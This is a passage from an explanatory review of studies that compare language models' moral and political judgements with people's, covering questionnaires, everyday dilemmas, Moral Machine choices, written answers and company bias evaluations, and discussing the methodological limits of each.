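| Authority | 1.30 | 0.48 | conservatives |
| Purity | 1.70 | 0.65 | conservatives |

A habit of agreeing with statements would also produce this apparently mixed profile. Liberals agree more than conservatives with statements about care and fairness, and conservatives agree more with statements about the other three foundations. A respondent who strongly agreed with everything would therefore be closest to liberals on the first two foundations and to conservatives on the other three, whatever their values. Smith-Vaniz and colleagues acknowledge that the models may tend to answer affirmatively. Statements worded in the opposite direction would help to distinguish this tendency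 from mixed moral views.

Subtracting one column from the other shows that the two groups of people differ by about one point on purity but only 0.3 on loyalty. Loyalty may therefore be the least useful of the five foundations for identifying a model's politics, even though it is where Kirgis found the models furthest from the public.

The researchers then told the models to answer as a liberal or a conservative. In the liberal role, the models' average scores were within 0.3 points of real liberals' averages on every foundation, although some of the differences were statistically significant. In the conservative role, their scores differed from real conservatives' averages by 0.44 to 0.80 points. Their answers in that role differed significantly from their default answers only on fairness, so the default answers were already close to the models' version of a conservative, though not to actual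 conservatives.

Adding a biography made the conservative role less realistic. When the models answered as characters such as a 61-year-old Protestant who owns a hardware store in small-town Iowa, their authority and purity scores differed from real conservatives' scores by nearly 1.4 points. Smith-Vaniz and colleagues suspect the models were stereotyping. However, the human data are from self-selected volunteers in 2009, who may not resemble conservatives today.

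### Abstract principles and concrete cases

In the default results, models endorsed questionnaire statements about authority and purity more strongly than people did, but judged violations of authority and purity in the vignettes more leniently. The two studies had few models in common and compared them with different groups of people, so this contrast is only suggestive.

Nunes, Almeida and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?*, had already given both the questionnaire and 68 vignettes to GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, which are now obsolete. Each conversation included both instruments, and they ran 100 conversations in each order. Gemini Pro and Llama 2 did not give usable answers. They first checked whether items about the same foundation received similar answers, using Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency for which 0.7 is a common minimum. GPT-4 averaged 0.81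 on the questionnaire and 0.72 on the vignettes, compared with 0.74 and 0.87 for people. Claude was very consistent on the vignettes (0.91) but not on the questionnaire (0.46).

Nunes and colleagues then tested whether the questionnaire scores predicted the vignette ratings. Among people, the scores explain 17% to 38% of the variation in ratings, and the score for each foundation is always a significant predictor of ratings for that foundation's vignettes. For example, people who say purity matters judge purity violations more harshly. For the two models, the scores explained at most about 10% of the variation, and usually less than 8%. Claude's purity score predicted its ratings for all the foundations, while loyalty was the only foundation where GPT-4's score predicted its ratings of the matching vignettes. The researchers call this gap between professed values and concrete judgements moral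 hypocrisy.

The method cannot fully support that conclusion, because it treats each run of a model as a separate person. People's scores correlate because people have different values, while runs of one model may differ mostly by chance. A model that gave care the highest score on the questionnaire and condemned every act of cruelty, in every run, would be coherent, but its scores would never vary, so they could not explain any variation in its ratings.

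Later work avoids this problem by comparing different models. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) correlated the questionnaire scores of 16 models with the advice they gave on realistic dilemmas, such as whether to stand up to an authority figure. The correlations were weak or negative. This supports the existence of a gap but doesn't replicate the earlier experiment, because the models' concrete task was to give advice instead of rating wrongs. With only 16 models, a correlation must reach about 0.5 to be distinguishable from chance, so the study could have missed a moderate link. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, treats the gap as systematic but relies on the 2024 study for this. It is still uncertain whether the latest models have the gap.

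### Moral foundations inside open models

Researchers can also examine a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while it processes text. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* examined them in seven open base models and their post-trained versions. For each foundation, the researchers averaged the activations for its vignettes and subtracted the average for other scenarios. The difference is a direction in the space of activations, and text about that foundation should produce activations further along it. They checked this with Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation.

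All five foundations were distinguishable in all seven base models, although the weakest cases were only slightly better than chance. So training to predict text was enough for the distinctions to form. The effect of post-training varied by model. For example, it made care more distinct in Llama 3.1 8B but blurred all five foundations in Qwen2.5 7B.

The researchers next pushed the activations along each direction while the models answered a newer version of the questionnaire. In 68 of 70 combinations of a model and a foundation, the score rose or fell roughly in proportion to the push. The directions came from concrete scenarios but changed the answers to abstract statements, so the two kinds of judgement share at least some internal mechanisms. The pushes also changed where the models placed themselves politically, with loyalty, authority and purity linked to conservatism as they are in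 people.

This makes it harder to dismiss questionnaire scores as noise. But it doesn't show which foundations a model favours by default, because a model needs some representation of purity just to describe what offends religious people. The researchers also take the separate directions as support for several foundations over a single dimension of harm. But a model could separate the vignettes by subject without treating them as different kinds of moral concern, since purity vignettes tend to involve sex, food and the body, and authority vignettes involve parents, teachers and bosses.

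### Whether tests made for people work on models

Psychologists validate a test by giving it to many people and checking that the scores correlate and predict behaviour as expected. With language models, it is unclear what should count as a respondent. Nunes and colleagues counted each run as one, while Jung and colleagues counted each model. Internal consistency and factor analysis, two standard checks on a test, depend on that choice, so Jung and colleagues left them out.

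The checks the researchers did make had uneven results. They gave the moral foundations questionnaire and two tests of prejudice to 17 models, five times each. When they reworded the items, most models changed their answers no more often than 150 US participants did. But many answers changed when the researchers reversed the order of the options, for example by listing "strongly agree" first. The least consistent model kept only 19% of its answers on a sexism test. Scores can therefore partly reflect the layout of the options, a weakness that also affects forced-choice polls.

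A test can also give stable scores but measure the wrong thing. Jung and colleagues suggest that direct questions on sensitive subjects may trigger cautious answers learned in post-training, while ordinary tasks do not. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored low on the sexism test but filled reference letters for women with words about warmth and kindness. Similarly, a model that rates care as extremely relevant may have learned that this is the acceptable answer, without giving care any special weight when it advises someone.

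Models may also have been trained on the published tests. Both instruments have been public for more than a decade, along with articles explaining which answers are typical of liberals and conservatives. The rewording experiment is somewhat reassuring, because the new wordings could not have been in the training data and most answers stayed about as stable as people's. But it is weaker evidence against familiarity with the theory than against simple recall of particular sentences, since a model might recognise a reworded purity item as easily as the original and give the answer the literature predicts.

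New test material is a better safeguard. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) built a new moral foundations dataset for models instead of reusing the published tests. To measure progressive and mainstream views, researchers would also need a current national sample of people to rate the new scenarios and report their own politics. They could then compare a model's ratings with those of liberals, conservatives and the public as a whole, using scenarios that the model had not seen in training.

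## Judgments of everyday dilemmas and the reasons given

Someone with two children might refuse to pay for a brother's graduate school despite being able to afford it. No political party has a position on whether that is wrong, so a model can't take its answer from a familiar political debate, as it can with abortion or the death penalty. Researchers can also compare the reasons people and models give. One person might excuse the refusal because parents should put their children first, and another because everyone may spend their money as they like. These two people agree about this case, but they might disagree if the person refusing had no children.

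Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) argue in *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas* that survey questions oversimplify this kind of judgment. They instead used "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict from their own lives and strangers decide who was at fault.

### Ten thousand posts and seven models

Sachdeva and van Nuenen collected 10,826 posts from October 2022 to March 2023, a period they believed was too recent to be in the models' training data. Commenters choose among five verdicts: the poster is at fault, the other party is, both are, neither is, or there is too little information. The forum's official verdict is the one in the comment with the highest score (upvotes minus downvotes). Seven models, all now long out of date, gave a verdict and a short explanation for every post.

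The forum cleared the poster and blamed the other party in 76.4% of cases. GPT-4 did so in 75%, Claude Haiku in 86.9% and the small Llama 2 model in 1%. Most of the models were fairly consistent when asked again, but they often disagreed with one another. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. GPT-4 scored 0.85 across its own repeated answers and 0.34 with the forum, the highest of the seven models.

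GPT-4 and the forum cleared posters almost equally often, but an alpha of 0.34 implies that they gave the same verdict on only about 73% of posts. A model that cleared every poster would have matched the forum on 76.4%. Similar overall rates are therefore weak evidence that a model agrees with people about individual cases.

The explanations sometimes differed even when the verdicts matched. One poster had refused to buy emergency contraception for an 18-year-old sister whose social anxiety made her afraid to ask the shop's staff for it. The top commenter blamed the poster for trying to teach her a lesson when her future was at stake. The seven models gave four different verdicts. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 also blamed the poster, but for a lack of empathy. Most of the models weighed the sister's need for support against her need for independence and put little emphasis on the emergency contraception.

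Sachdeva and van Nuenen also trained a classifier to find six moral themes in the explanations. The models tended to mention fairness more often and feelings less often than the top commenters did.

### Whose verdicts the forum records

Sachdeva and van Nuenen describe Reddit's users as overwhelmingly young, more often male than female, better educated than the general population, and liberal or libertarian, and assume that the forum's members are similar. The forum's verdicts therefore can't be treated as the mainstream view of any country's adults. A model that agrees with the forum could be mainstream, progressive or both, and researchers would need a national sample's verdicts on the same dilemmas to tell which.

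The sample of dilemmas is also skewed, because people who feel wronged are more likely to post than people who have obviously behaved badly. This partly explains why the forum clears most posters. The official verdict is an imperfect baseline too, because it comes from a single popular comment and may not match what most commenters think.

### When people disagree

In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) avoided that weakness by counting all the commenters' verdicts. They started with 22,451 posts from the second half of 2024. Models tend to side with whoever tells the story and may have seen the forum in training, so the researchers had GPT-4o mini retell each dilemma without the forum's typical framing. They asked it three times whether each retelling still resembled a forum post and kept only the 1,618 dilemmas (7.2%) that it never flagged. These had 51,776 human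 judgments, or about 32 each.

On the original posts, models agreed with commenters much less when over 90% of commenters blamed the narrator than when over 90% defended the narrator. This difference almost disappeared with the retold versions.

The researchers asked ten models, including OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whether the main character's behaviour was acceptable and why. They ran each model as many times as there were human judgments on that dilemma. They measured the gap between the share of people who called the behaviour acceptable and the share of runs in which the model did.

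Suppose 60% of people call the behaviour acceptable and 40% call it unacceptable. The table compares three invented models with them.

| Invented model | Runs that side with the 60% | Matches the majority? | Gap from people | Agreement with a randomly chosen person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always sides with the 60% | 100% | yes | 40 points | 60% |
| Splits as people do | 60% | yes | 0 points | 52% |
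| Leans slightly towards the 40% | 45% | no | 15 points | 49% |

The first model is mainstream when judged by the majority view, but it never expresses the view of 40% of people. Its distribution of answers matches people's less closely than that of the third model, which usually gives the minority's answer. However, the first model agrees with a randomly chosen person more often than either of the others, so always siding with the majority makes sense if the aim is to agree with as many people as possible. Whether models should reproduce people's disagreements, a goal called distributional pluralism, is a question of value alignment.

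A narrow answer distribution can also make a mainstream model look progressive. Suppose the most liberal people split 95/5 on the same dilemma. The first model is then five points from them and 40 points from the public, although both groups favour the verdict it gives. If the most conservative people were nearly unanimous instead, the same model would look conservative.

Russo and colleagues found an average gap of about 25 percentage points between the verdicts of commenters and those of OpenAI's models, which did best among individual models. A panel that mixed answers from several models had a gap of 22 points. The models were close to people where at least 90% of commenters agreed. Where commenters split almost evenly, the gap was about 34 points for OpenAI's models and 30 for the panel, and even the best models often gave a single dominant verdict. Assigning the models ages, genders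 or political leanings based on the commenters' own did not close the gap.

The average gap of 25 points could come from a model that always gave the majority verdict or from one that answered at random. The dilemmas are spread evenly over five bands, from those on which 50–60% of people agreed to those on which 90–100% did. If agreement averages the midpoint of each band, always giving the majority verdict would produce gaps of 45, 35, 25, 15 and 5 points, and tossing a coin would produce the same gaps in reverse order. The models were not tossing a coin, because their gaps were largest where people were most divided, which is where a coin's would be smallest. But a model that gave the same verdict every time it was asked about a dilemma would have a gap of at least 40 points in the most divided band. The models' gap there was smaller, so their answers must have varied on some of those dilemmas.

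### Autonomy, care and well-being

To compare the reasons, Russo and colleagues used a language model to extract the values mentioned in each explanation. They then merged 3,783 different expressions into 60 values with the help of another model and five human reviewers. Nine of the ten most common values were the same for models and people, but the models' top ten made up 81.6% of all the values they mentioned, compared with 35.2% for people's top ten.

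| Value | Share of models' mentions | Share of people's mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 22.3% | 5.5% |
| Care | 12.7% | 3.9% |
| Well-being | 10.9% | 2.2% |
| Respect | 7.8% | 4.2% |
| Compassion | 6.6% | 4.5% |
| Honesty | 4.7% | 3.5% |
| Justice | 3.6% | 2.2% |

Autonomy, care and well-being together account for 46% of the models' mentions and 12% of people's. The models' narrower focus is partly expected, because about 32 people explained their verdicts on each dilemma, while each model's explanations all came from a single system.

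It isn't clear that these priorities are progressive. Care is one of the moral foundations that liberals emphasise, but autonomy can justify refusing to help a relative as easily as living unconventionally. Inclusivity, a word often associated with the left, topped the list of values that people mentioned disproportionately more often than models did, but in a family quarrel it may only mean inviting a cousin to a wedding. The models' priorities seem closer to a counsellor's than to a political movement's, although the study did not test this.

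The narrow set of values seems to contribute to the narrow verdicts. When the researchers gave the models varied sets of values, drawn according to how often people mention each value on that topic, the average gap fell from 22 points to 8, and from 24 to 11 on 300 new dilemmas. In the most divided cases they report a gap of 5 points, which is surprisingly small. Even if a model had exactly the right probability of each verdict, chance alone would make 32 runs differ from an even split among 32 people by about 7 points on average.

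### The same verdict for a different reason

*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) examined the reasons behind matching verdicts from people and newer models. Three people judged each of 500 short cases from ETHICS, an older collection of moral test questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority verdict in 88–89% of cases. For three of the five types of case, people and models also picked their reasons from a fixed list.

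In one case, somebody asks a driver, "Aren't you supposed to pay with cash at the toll booth?" and the driver replies, "No because I stole this car." All three people and all seven models rejected this excuse. Two of the three people classed it as irrelevant, presumably because stealing a car doesn't cancel the duty to pay a toll. All the models classed it as morally wrong, which is a judgment about the theft.

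Both reasons support the same verdict, but one gives priority to the duty and the other to the driver's wrongdoing. The difference would matter if the driver had said, "No, because I borrowed this car." Someone who asks whether the excuse has any bearing on the toll would reject this one too, but someone who rejected the first excuse only because theft is wrong would need a new reason to reject this one. The researchers did not test such variations, so it is unknown whether the models' verdicts would change.

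The pattern was common in the 100 cases about duties and excuses. People most often called an excuse irrelevant (37.9% of their choices), while the three leading models most often called it morally wrong (57.0%). The moral principle people cited most often in these cases was keeping promises, which the models cited much less. The models put more weight on harm, respect and justice. Promise-keeping belongs to neither the left nor the right, so this difference in moral priorities has no obvious political direction.

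Sometimes the different priorities led to different verdicts. All three people agreed that someone who sold a customer a nice truck deserves the customer's recommendation, but the leading models disagreed. Machidon and colleagues suggest that people saw a recommendation as a fair return for good service, whereas the models required a more formal entitlement.

People also disagree about reasons. The researchers measured overlap by dividing the number of principles that two respondents both chose by the number that at least one of them chose. In cases of everyday wrongdoing, the average overlap was 0.42 between two people and 0.35 between a person and a model, so the models differed from people only slightly more than people differed from each other. The three leading models were much more alike, with an overlap of 0.69.

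The human baseline also comes from a pool of only five people with a broadly Central European background, so one person's habits could noticeably change the results. Machidon and colleagues acknowledge that a model's stated reason may not be what produced its verdict.

### Near-certain answers to divisive questions

Models' answers can be narrower than people's even when both lean the same way. The best-known example comes from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail. It collected 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories, according to *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025). In *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (2023), Takemoto described up to 50,000 such accidents to each of four early models and asked them to choose between two outcomes for each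 accident. The models mostly shared people's broad preferences but tended to be more uncompromising.

bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2024), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, extended the test to 52 models. They scored each preference as the difference between how often a respondent spares one type of character and how often they spare the other. A score of 0.6 for people over pets means sparing the people about 80% of the time and the pets 20%. The table converts some of their rounded scores in this way.

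| Whom to spare | People's choices | GPT-4's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Humans rather than pets | 80% | over 95% |
| The larger group | 80% | over 95% |
| Pedestrians rather than passengers | 55% | 75% |
| Women rather than men | 55% | 70% |
| Athletic people rather than people who are obese or less fit | 60% | 45% |

GPT-4 exaggerated four of the five preferences and slightly reversed the last. The newer GPT-4o models also favoured the young over the old less than people did, about 60% of the time compared with 75%. Reluctance to rank lives by age or fitness is consistent with treating people equally, but a stronger preference for saving women is not. The models' answers are therefore not just a more extreme version of public opinion.

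Averaging also hides how firm each person's preferences are, as it did in the world surveys, so we can't conclude from these results that GPT-4 is less compromising than a typical person.

In *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 727 Americans rate the morality of 144 scenarios from −4 to 4 and gave the same scenarios to four models. GPT-5's ratings had a correlation of 0.97 with people's average ratings. But correlation doesn't detect exaggeration, since a model that doubled every human rating would have a correlation of 1. GPT-5's ratings typically differed from the human average by about one point on the nine-point scale.

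When the researchers asked each model for its rating 500 times, the spread of its answers poorly matched the disagreement among people. Asking the model what share of people would choose each rating, or how widely people's ratings would vary, generally gave a better match. For GPT-5, asking directly for the shares was among the best methods.

A model can therefore give nearly the same answer every time and still estimate fairly well how much people disagree. A user who asks only whether an action was wrong gets the model's answer and may never learn that people are divided.

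## Written answers to open questions and real conversations

People usually ask a chatbot for an explanation, an essay or a speech, and seldom ask it to choose between "agree" and "strongly agree". Its reply may argue for one side, set out several or avoid the question. Tests that collect such replies are closer to ordinary use than questionnaires are, but their results also depend on who judges which side each reply supports.

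### What changed when models could write freely

*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024), the best-known comparison of the two approaches, tested ten models, all now obsolete, on the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test. The test offers four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. Most earlier studies had told the models to pick one. Without that instruction, every model failed to pick an answer at least about a quarter of the time, and three of the four GPT models never picked one. The researchers read 100 of the replies that chose no option. The model refused to answer in only 6% of them, argued one side in 22%, and argued both sides in 63%, so forcing a choice often turned a balanced reply into an opinion.

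The forced opinions also depended on tiny changes in wording. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when prompted for its "thoughts", but disagreed when prompted for its "view". Such rewording could move a model further on the test's chart than the distance between Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's positions.

Röttger and colleagues then had GPT-3.5 and a Mistral model write blog posts, opinion pieces and similar texts about each statement. GPT-3.5 went from mostly agreeing in multiple choice to mostly disagreeing in writing on 19 statements, and Mistral did so on 23. Neither model changed in the other direction on any statement. Most of the changes were towards the right on economic questions and towards the libertarian end on social ones.

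This one-way pattern suggests that the models' politics may not have shifted. If a model tends to agree with any quiz statement, or to criticise whatever it writes about, switching formats will turn agreement into disagreement regardless of the subject. The apparent political shift then depends on how the quiz statements are worded. For example, a model that stops agreeing that sex outside marriage is immoral looks more libertarian. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) still cites this tendency to agree as a reason to test written answers alongside multiple choice.

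The prompts for the written answers also constrained the models, by telling them to take a clear stance. The study therefore compared two kinds of forced answer, and a model that could write whatever it liked might have answered differently from both.

### Whether the format still matters

Evidence from later studies is mixed, and little of it concerns moral issues. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) tested seven post-trained models for geopolitical bias, first by forced choice and then by letting them explain their reasoning before choosing. Six leaned the same way in both formats, and the seventh was close to neutral in both. But every answer still had to end in A or B, so the experiment can't show what the models would have written without that requirement.

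*Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found larger effects. A Mistral model had the highest bias score on closed questions and the lowest on open ones, though some of that drop may be because the program that classified the open answers sometimes labeled them "unknown" too readily. *GYROval* (2026) reviews earlier research and reports that scholars disagree even about the direction of the effect. One team found that forced choices look almost random after corrections for the order and labels of the options, while another found that cultural patterns become stronger without fixed options.

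*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the Political Compass Test as a consistent way to compare many models, and cites evidence that they lean in the same direction across different questionnaires. This is compatible with the 2024 results, in which GPT-3.5 and Mistral stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant under every rewording, although many of their individual answers changed. A change of format can therefore alter a mixed profile, which consists of individual answers, without changing the general lean.

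### Thirty-word answers to American questions

The Washington Post's test in June 2026 used written answers from current models to questions that Schaul took from the study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall. The prompt set a 30-word limit and asked for simple language and no first person. The newspaper asked every question five times and had a small OpenAI model code the repeats. That model agreed with Schaul's hand coding in 98% of cases. The shares of left-leaning and right-leaning arguments stayed fairly stable across the repeats.

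The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the shares for each model:

| Model | Only left-leaning arguments | Remaining answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 17% both sides, 3% only right-leaning |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 30% both sides or only right-leaning |
| Gab's Arya | 50% | 50% both sides or only right-leaning |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 57% both sides |
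| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 60% both sides or only right-leaning |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 93% both sides |

These percentages fit a list of 30 questions, so each question counts for about three percentage points. Claude and Grok differed by only one left-leaning answer, although Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model.

Among the questions that Schaul and The Decoder mention, those on the death penalty, transgender rights and using the military to conquer territory are at least largely moral. The rest concern the economy or how elections work, and GPT-5.5 took the left-leaning side on all of these and on the death penalty. Grok leaned left overall but gave only right-leaning arguments on transgender rights, which brings it closer to most Americans on this issue, if Gallup's question about changing one's gender is a fair guide. This is some evidence that Grok has a mixed profile,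 but three moral questions are too few to describe any model's moral views.

The word limit may have made some models look more one-sided than they usually are. An Anthropic spokesperson told Schaul that the test doesn't reflect how most people use the company's products and that Claude generally has more room for context. A model that normally gives the opposing case in its second paragraph would have no room for it in 30 words. Gemini's answers show that two sides can fit within the limit, but the limit could still have affected the other models. Repeating the test at several lengths would show whether it did.

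OpenAI and Google said they couldn't reproduce the one-sided answers. One possible reason is that Schaul used the models through their developer interfaces with his own standing instructions, while ChatGPT and the Gemini app come with their companies' instructions, which may ask for balance.

The Decoder objects that some right-leaning positions conflict with scientific consensus or human rights, so counting left and right arguments may be too simple. Gemini was the only model to offer an argument for conquering territory, saying that conquest could strengthen the US economy, and this counts as balance under that method. When nearly everyone holds the same view, a reply that gives both sides equal space is further from public opinion than a one-sided reply.

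### Writing tasks before Sweden's election

A team led from Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg collected far more text and reached a different conclusion. It used the method of *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025). *IssueBench* extracted 3,916 templates, such as "write a blog about", from real requests to chatbots, combined them with 212 political issues, and tested eight models from 2024. Each model took one stance in at least half of its texts on an issue, and did so for at least 70% of the issues. On a subset of 20 issues, all eight models were closer to the opinions of Democratic voters than to those of Republican voters.

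Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, translated 77 of the templates into Swedish and combined them with 107 policy proposals. Most proposals came from online quizzes that match Swedish voters with parties. Each prompt stated a proposal plainly, called it a good idea or called it a bad idea. Six models produced about 148,000 texts in July and August 2026, before the parliamentary election of 13 September.

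Gemini 2.5 Flash then sorted the texts into five stances, from exclusively for the proposal (+2) to exclusively against it (−2), with refusals counted separately. On introducing a third legal gender, for example, Grok 4.3 wrote 11 texts exclusively for, one mostly for, 25 neutral, 17 mostly against and 20 exclusively against. It also refused three times. Its score is

(2 × 11 + 1 − 17 − 2 × 20) / 74 = −0.46

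The other five models averaged +0.83. The quizzes record each party's position on a proposal as −2, −1, +1 or +2. Bruinsma and colleagues compared the models' scores with these positions and averaged the differences over 97 proposals. The centre-left Social Democrats, Sweden's largest party, were closest to all six models, but none of the differences between parties was statistically significant. In Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), Bruinsma says the models often end up towards the middle of Swedish politics.

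The table shows how many of the 107 proposals drew exclusively supportive texts at least half the time, and how many drew neutral ones. The last two columns give the average published distance to the four parties that opposed the outgoing government and to the four that formed or supported it. A smaller distance means greater agreement.

| Model | Mostly exclusive support | Mostly neutral | Distance from opposition parties | Distance from government side |
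|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 31 | 1.57 | 1.67 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 38 | 11 | 1.57 | 1.69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 43 | 1.58 | 1.66 |
| Mistral Large | 31 | 22 | 1.55 | 1.67 |
| GPT Chat Latest | 2 | 77 | 1.61 | 1.63 |
| Grok 4.3 | 50 | 9 | 1.70 | 1.58 |

No model mostly opposed any of the 107 proposals. The wording of the prompts probably explains much of this. Bruinsma and colleagues' example of a neutral prompt is a request for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which invites arguments in favour. In the original *IssueBench*, the prompts named only a topic, such as capitalism, and GPT-4o mini was mostly negative on 44 of the 212 issues, though these included domestic violence and racial discrimination.

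The scores on gender show the same problem. The five models other than Grok supported a third legal gender, but they also supported repealing the law on changing legal gender almost as strongly (+0.79), and Sweden's two most conservative parties demand that repeal. In both cases the models followed the wording of the prompt. Grok argued against the third gender and strongly for the repeal (+1.92), so a habit of agreement can't explain its position.

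Grok was also more supportive than the other models of deporting dual citizens, imprisoning children and banning burqas in public. The widest gap was on requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants, where Grok scored +1.22 and the others averaged −0.03. These comparisons are more reliable than the raw scores because every model received the same prompts. The classifier remains a weakness because the researchers have not finished checking its labels against human coding.

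### Why the American and Swedish results differ

Bruinsma and colleagues suggest that Sweden's politics are part of the explanation. Public opinion there is generally further left than in the United States, so a text that looks left-leaning to Americans may look moderate to Swedes. This could explain why models with left-leaning views end up near the Social Democrats. It can't explain why OpenAI's model gave one side in 83% of its answers to Schaul's questions but wrote mostly neutral texts on 77 of the 107 Swedish proposals, since whether a text presents one side or two doesn't depend on how left-leaning a country's voters are. The longer texts, the different tasks and questions, or a difference between the two versions of the model must explain that change.

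DeepSeek V4 Pro was often one-sided in both tests. Its position in Sweden was near the middle at least partly because of the scoring method. A model that supports both left-wing and right-wing proposals is close to the left on some and close to the right on others, so its average distance from each side is similar.

The distance measure also favours a moderate result. A model that wrote balanced texts would score 0 on every proposal. Its distance from a party would then equal the average strength of that party's positions, which must be between 1 and 2. The distances Bruinsma and colleagues report, from 1.45 to 1.92, all fall in that range. So a model with no views would appear closest to whichever party most often answered "agree" or "disagree" rather than "completely agree" or "completely disagree". This matters most for GPT, whose texts were mostly neutral.

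The number of parties also matters. With only two parties, a model is nearly always closer to one of them, while with eight it can resemble several in the middle. Grouping the Swedish parties into two camps, as in the table, puts five of the six models slightly closer to the opposition, which is mostly on the left, and Grok closer to the government side. The largest gap is about 0.12 on a scale that runs to 4, and gaps of that size could be due to chance.

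The results therefore conflict less than the headlines suggest. Much of the contrast comes from the methods. Sweden's electorate probably also contributes, though how much is unknown. Researchers could measure its effect by scoring the same texts against Swedish and American opinion on issues polled in both countries.

### A mix issue by issue

Neither of these studies gives a full list of each model's moral stances. Triedman and Shmatikov's *MillStone* gives a partial one, though its prompts required a choice between two positions and the models it tested date from 2024 and 2025. The five models that answered all the questions were almost unanimous on 26 issues. On average, they supported medical aid in dying in 98.9% of runs, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes in 98.7%, the death penalty in 17.3% and banning books from schools in none.

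The answers on medical aid in dying and the death penalty together give a mixed profile, because only the first matches the most common answer among Americans. Measured by shares, however, the models were further from the public on the issue where they held the mainstream view. The gaps from Gallup's latest figures are about 50 percentage points on medical aid in dying and 35 on the death penalty. (Gallup asks about morality and *MillStone* mostly about policy, so these gaps are rough.)

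The death penalty figure may also be too high. Triedman and Shmatikov worded each issue in six ways, and several of their averages are at or near one-sixth (16.7%) or five-sixths (83.3%). Medical marijuana, for example, had exactly 83.3% support. The simplest explanation is that all five models gave the same answer to five of the wordings and the opposite answer to the sixth. The models may have misread that wording, or the program that wrote it may have mislabelled which letter meant support. In either case, the models' real support for the death penalty could be close to zero, which would put them about 50 points from the public.

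Refusals distort some of the differences between models. Claude 3.5 Haiku supported gun control in 98.9% of runs and Claude Opus 4 in 14.4%, but Opus 4 refused to answer in 83.3% of runs. When it did answer, it supported gun control in about 86% of cases (14.4 / 16.7).

### How Americans rate the slant

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall had members of the public (a nationally representative sample, according to Schaul) rate the replies rather than coding them themselves. The replies were longer than those in Schaul's test and came from older models, but the raters also perceived most models as leaning left. Since two different kinds of judge reached similar conclusions, the lean is unlikely to come from one reporter's way of coding.

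The raters also said which replies they preferred. Hall told Schaul that they chose neutral answers even over ones that matched their own party, and liked it when a model tried to describe all the arguments. If the raters who score replies during post-training share this preference, their scores should push models towards balance rather than towards their own opinions. That would make the one-sided answers in Schaul's test harder to explain. However, the study surveyed the public rather than the people who train models.

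Ratings of slant help to show whether users will see a model as partisan, but they can't distinguish progressive from mainstream views. Raters may see support for legal abortion as left-leaning, for example, although most Americans share it.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic measure balance

The companies check whether their own models treat political viewpoints equally, rather than comparing the models with a population. A tester could ask for one essay in favour of gun control and another against it, then check whether the two are equally thorough and persuasive. A model whose default answers are strongly progressive can still pass if it helps both sides equally well when they ask.

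OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic has five questions, from an emotionally charged liberal one to an emotionally charged conservative one. On immigration, the neutral question asks about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy, while the charged conservative one calls immigration an invasion. GPT-5 thinking, one of the models under test, grades the replies from 0 (no bias) to 1 for five faults:

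- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's slant
- stating political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side when there are several legitimate ones
- refusing to answer without good reason

OpenAI reports that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower on bias than earlier models. The worst scores for older models were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote scored above zero. Bias was lowest on neutral and mildly slanted questions. Charged liberal prompts affected the replies more than charged conservative ones did, so a model that looks balanced on average may still favour one side when prompts are charged.

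Anthropic published its own automated test in November 2025. According to Briefly's *Anthropic's bot bias test shows Grok and Gemini are more "evenhanded"*, the test gave these scores for even-handedness:

| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

Both companies grade their own models, choose the topics and decide what counts as fair. Anthropic's test at least includes competitors and doesn't rank Claude first. Anthropic also acknowledges that political bias has no agreed definition. That matters for interpreting Grok's high score, because a later version gave only left-leaning arguments in 40% of its answers to Schaul and took conservative positions on gender and migration in Sweden. The change of version may explain some of the difference, but a model can also treat opposing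 requests equally and still express strong views when nobody has asked for a side.

The Swedish study allows a partial check by outsiders. The six models wrote supportive texts 83–93% of the time when a prompt called a proposal a good idea, and opposing texts 97–99% of the time when it called the proposal a bad idea. All six followed the prompt's position more often when it opposed a proposal, with the widest gap in GPT and the narrowest in Grok. The averages mix left-wing and right-wing proposals, however, so they don't show whether the models help one side more than the other.

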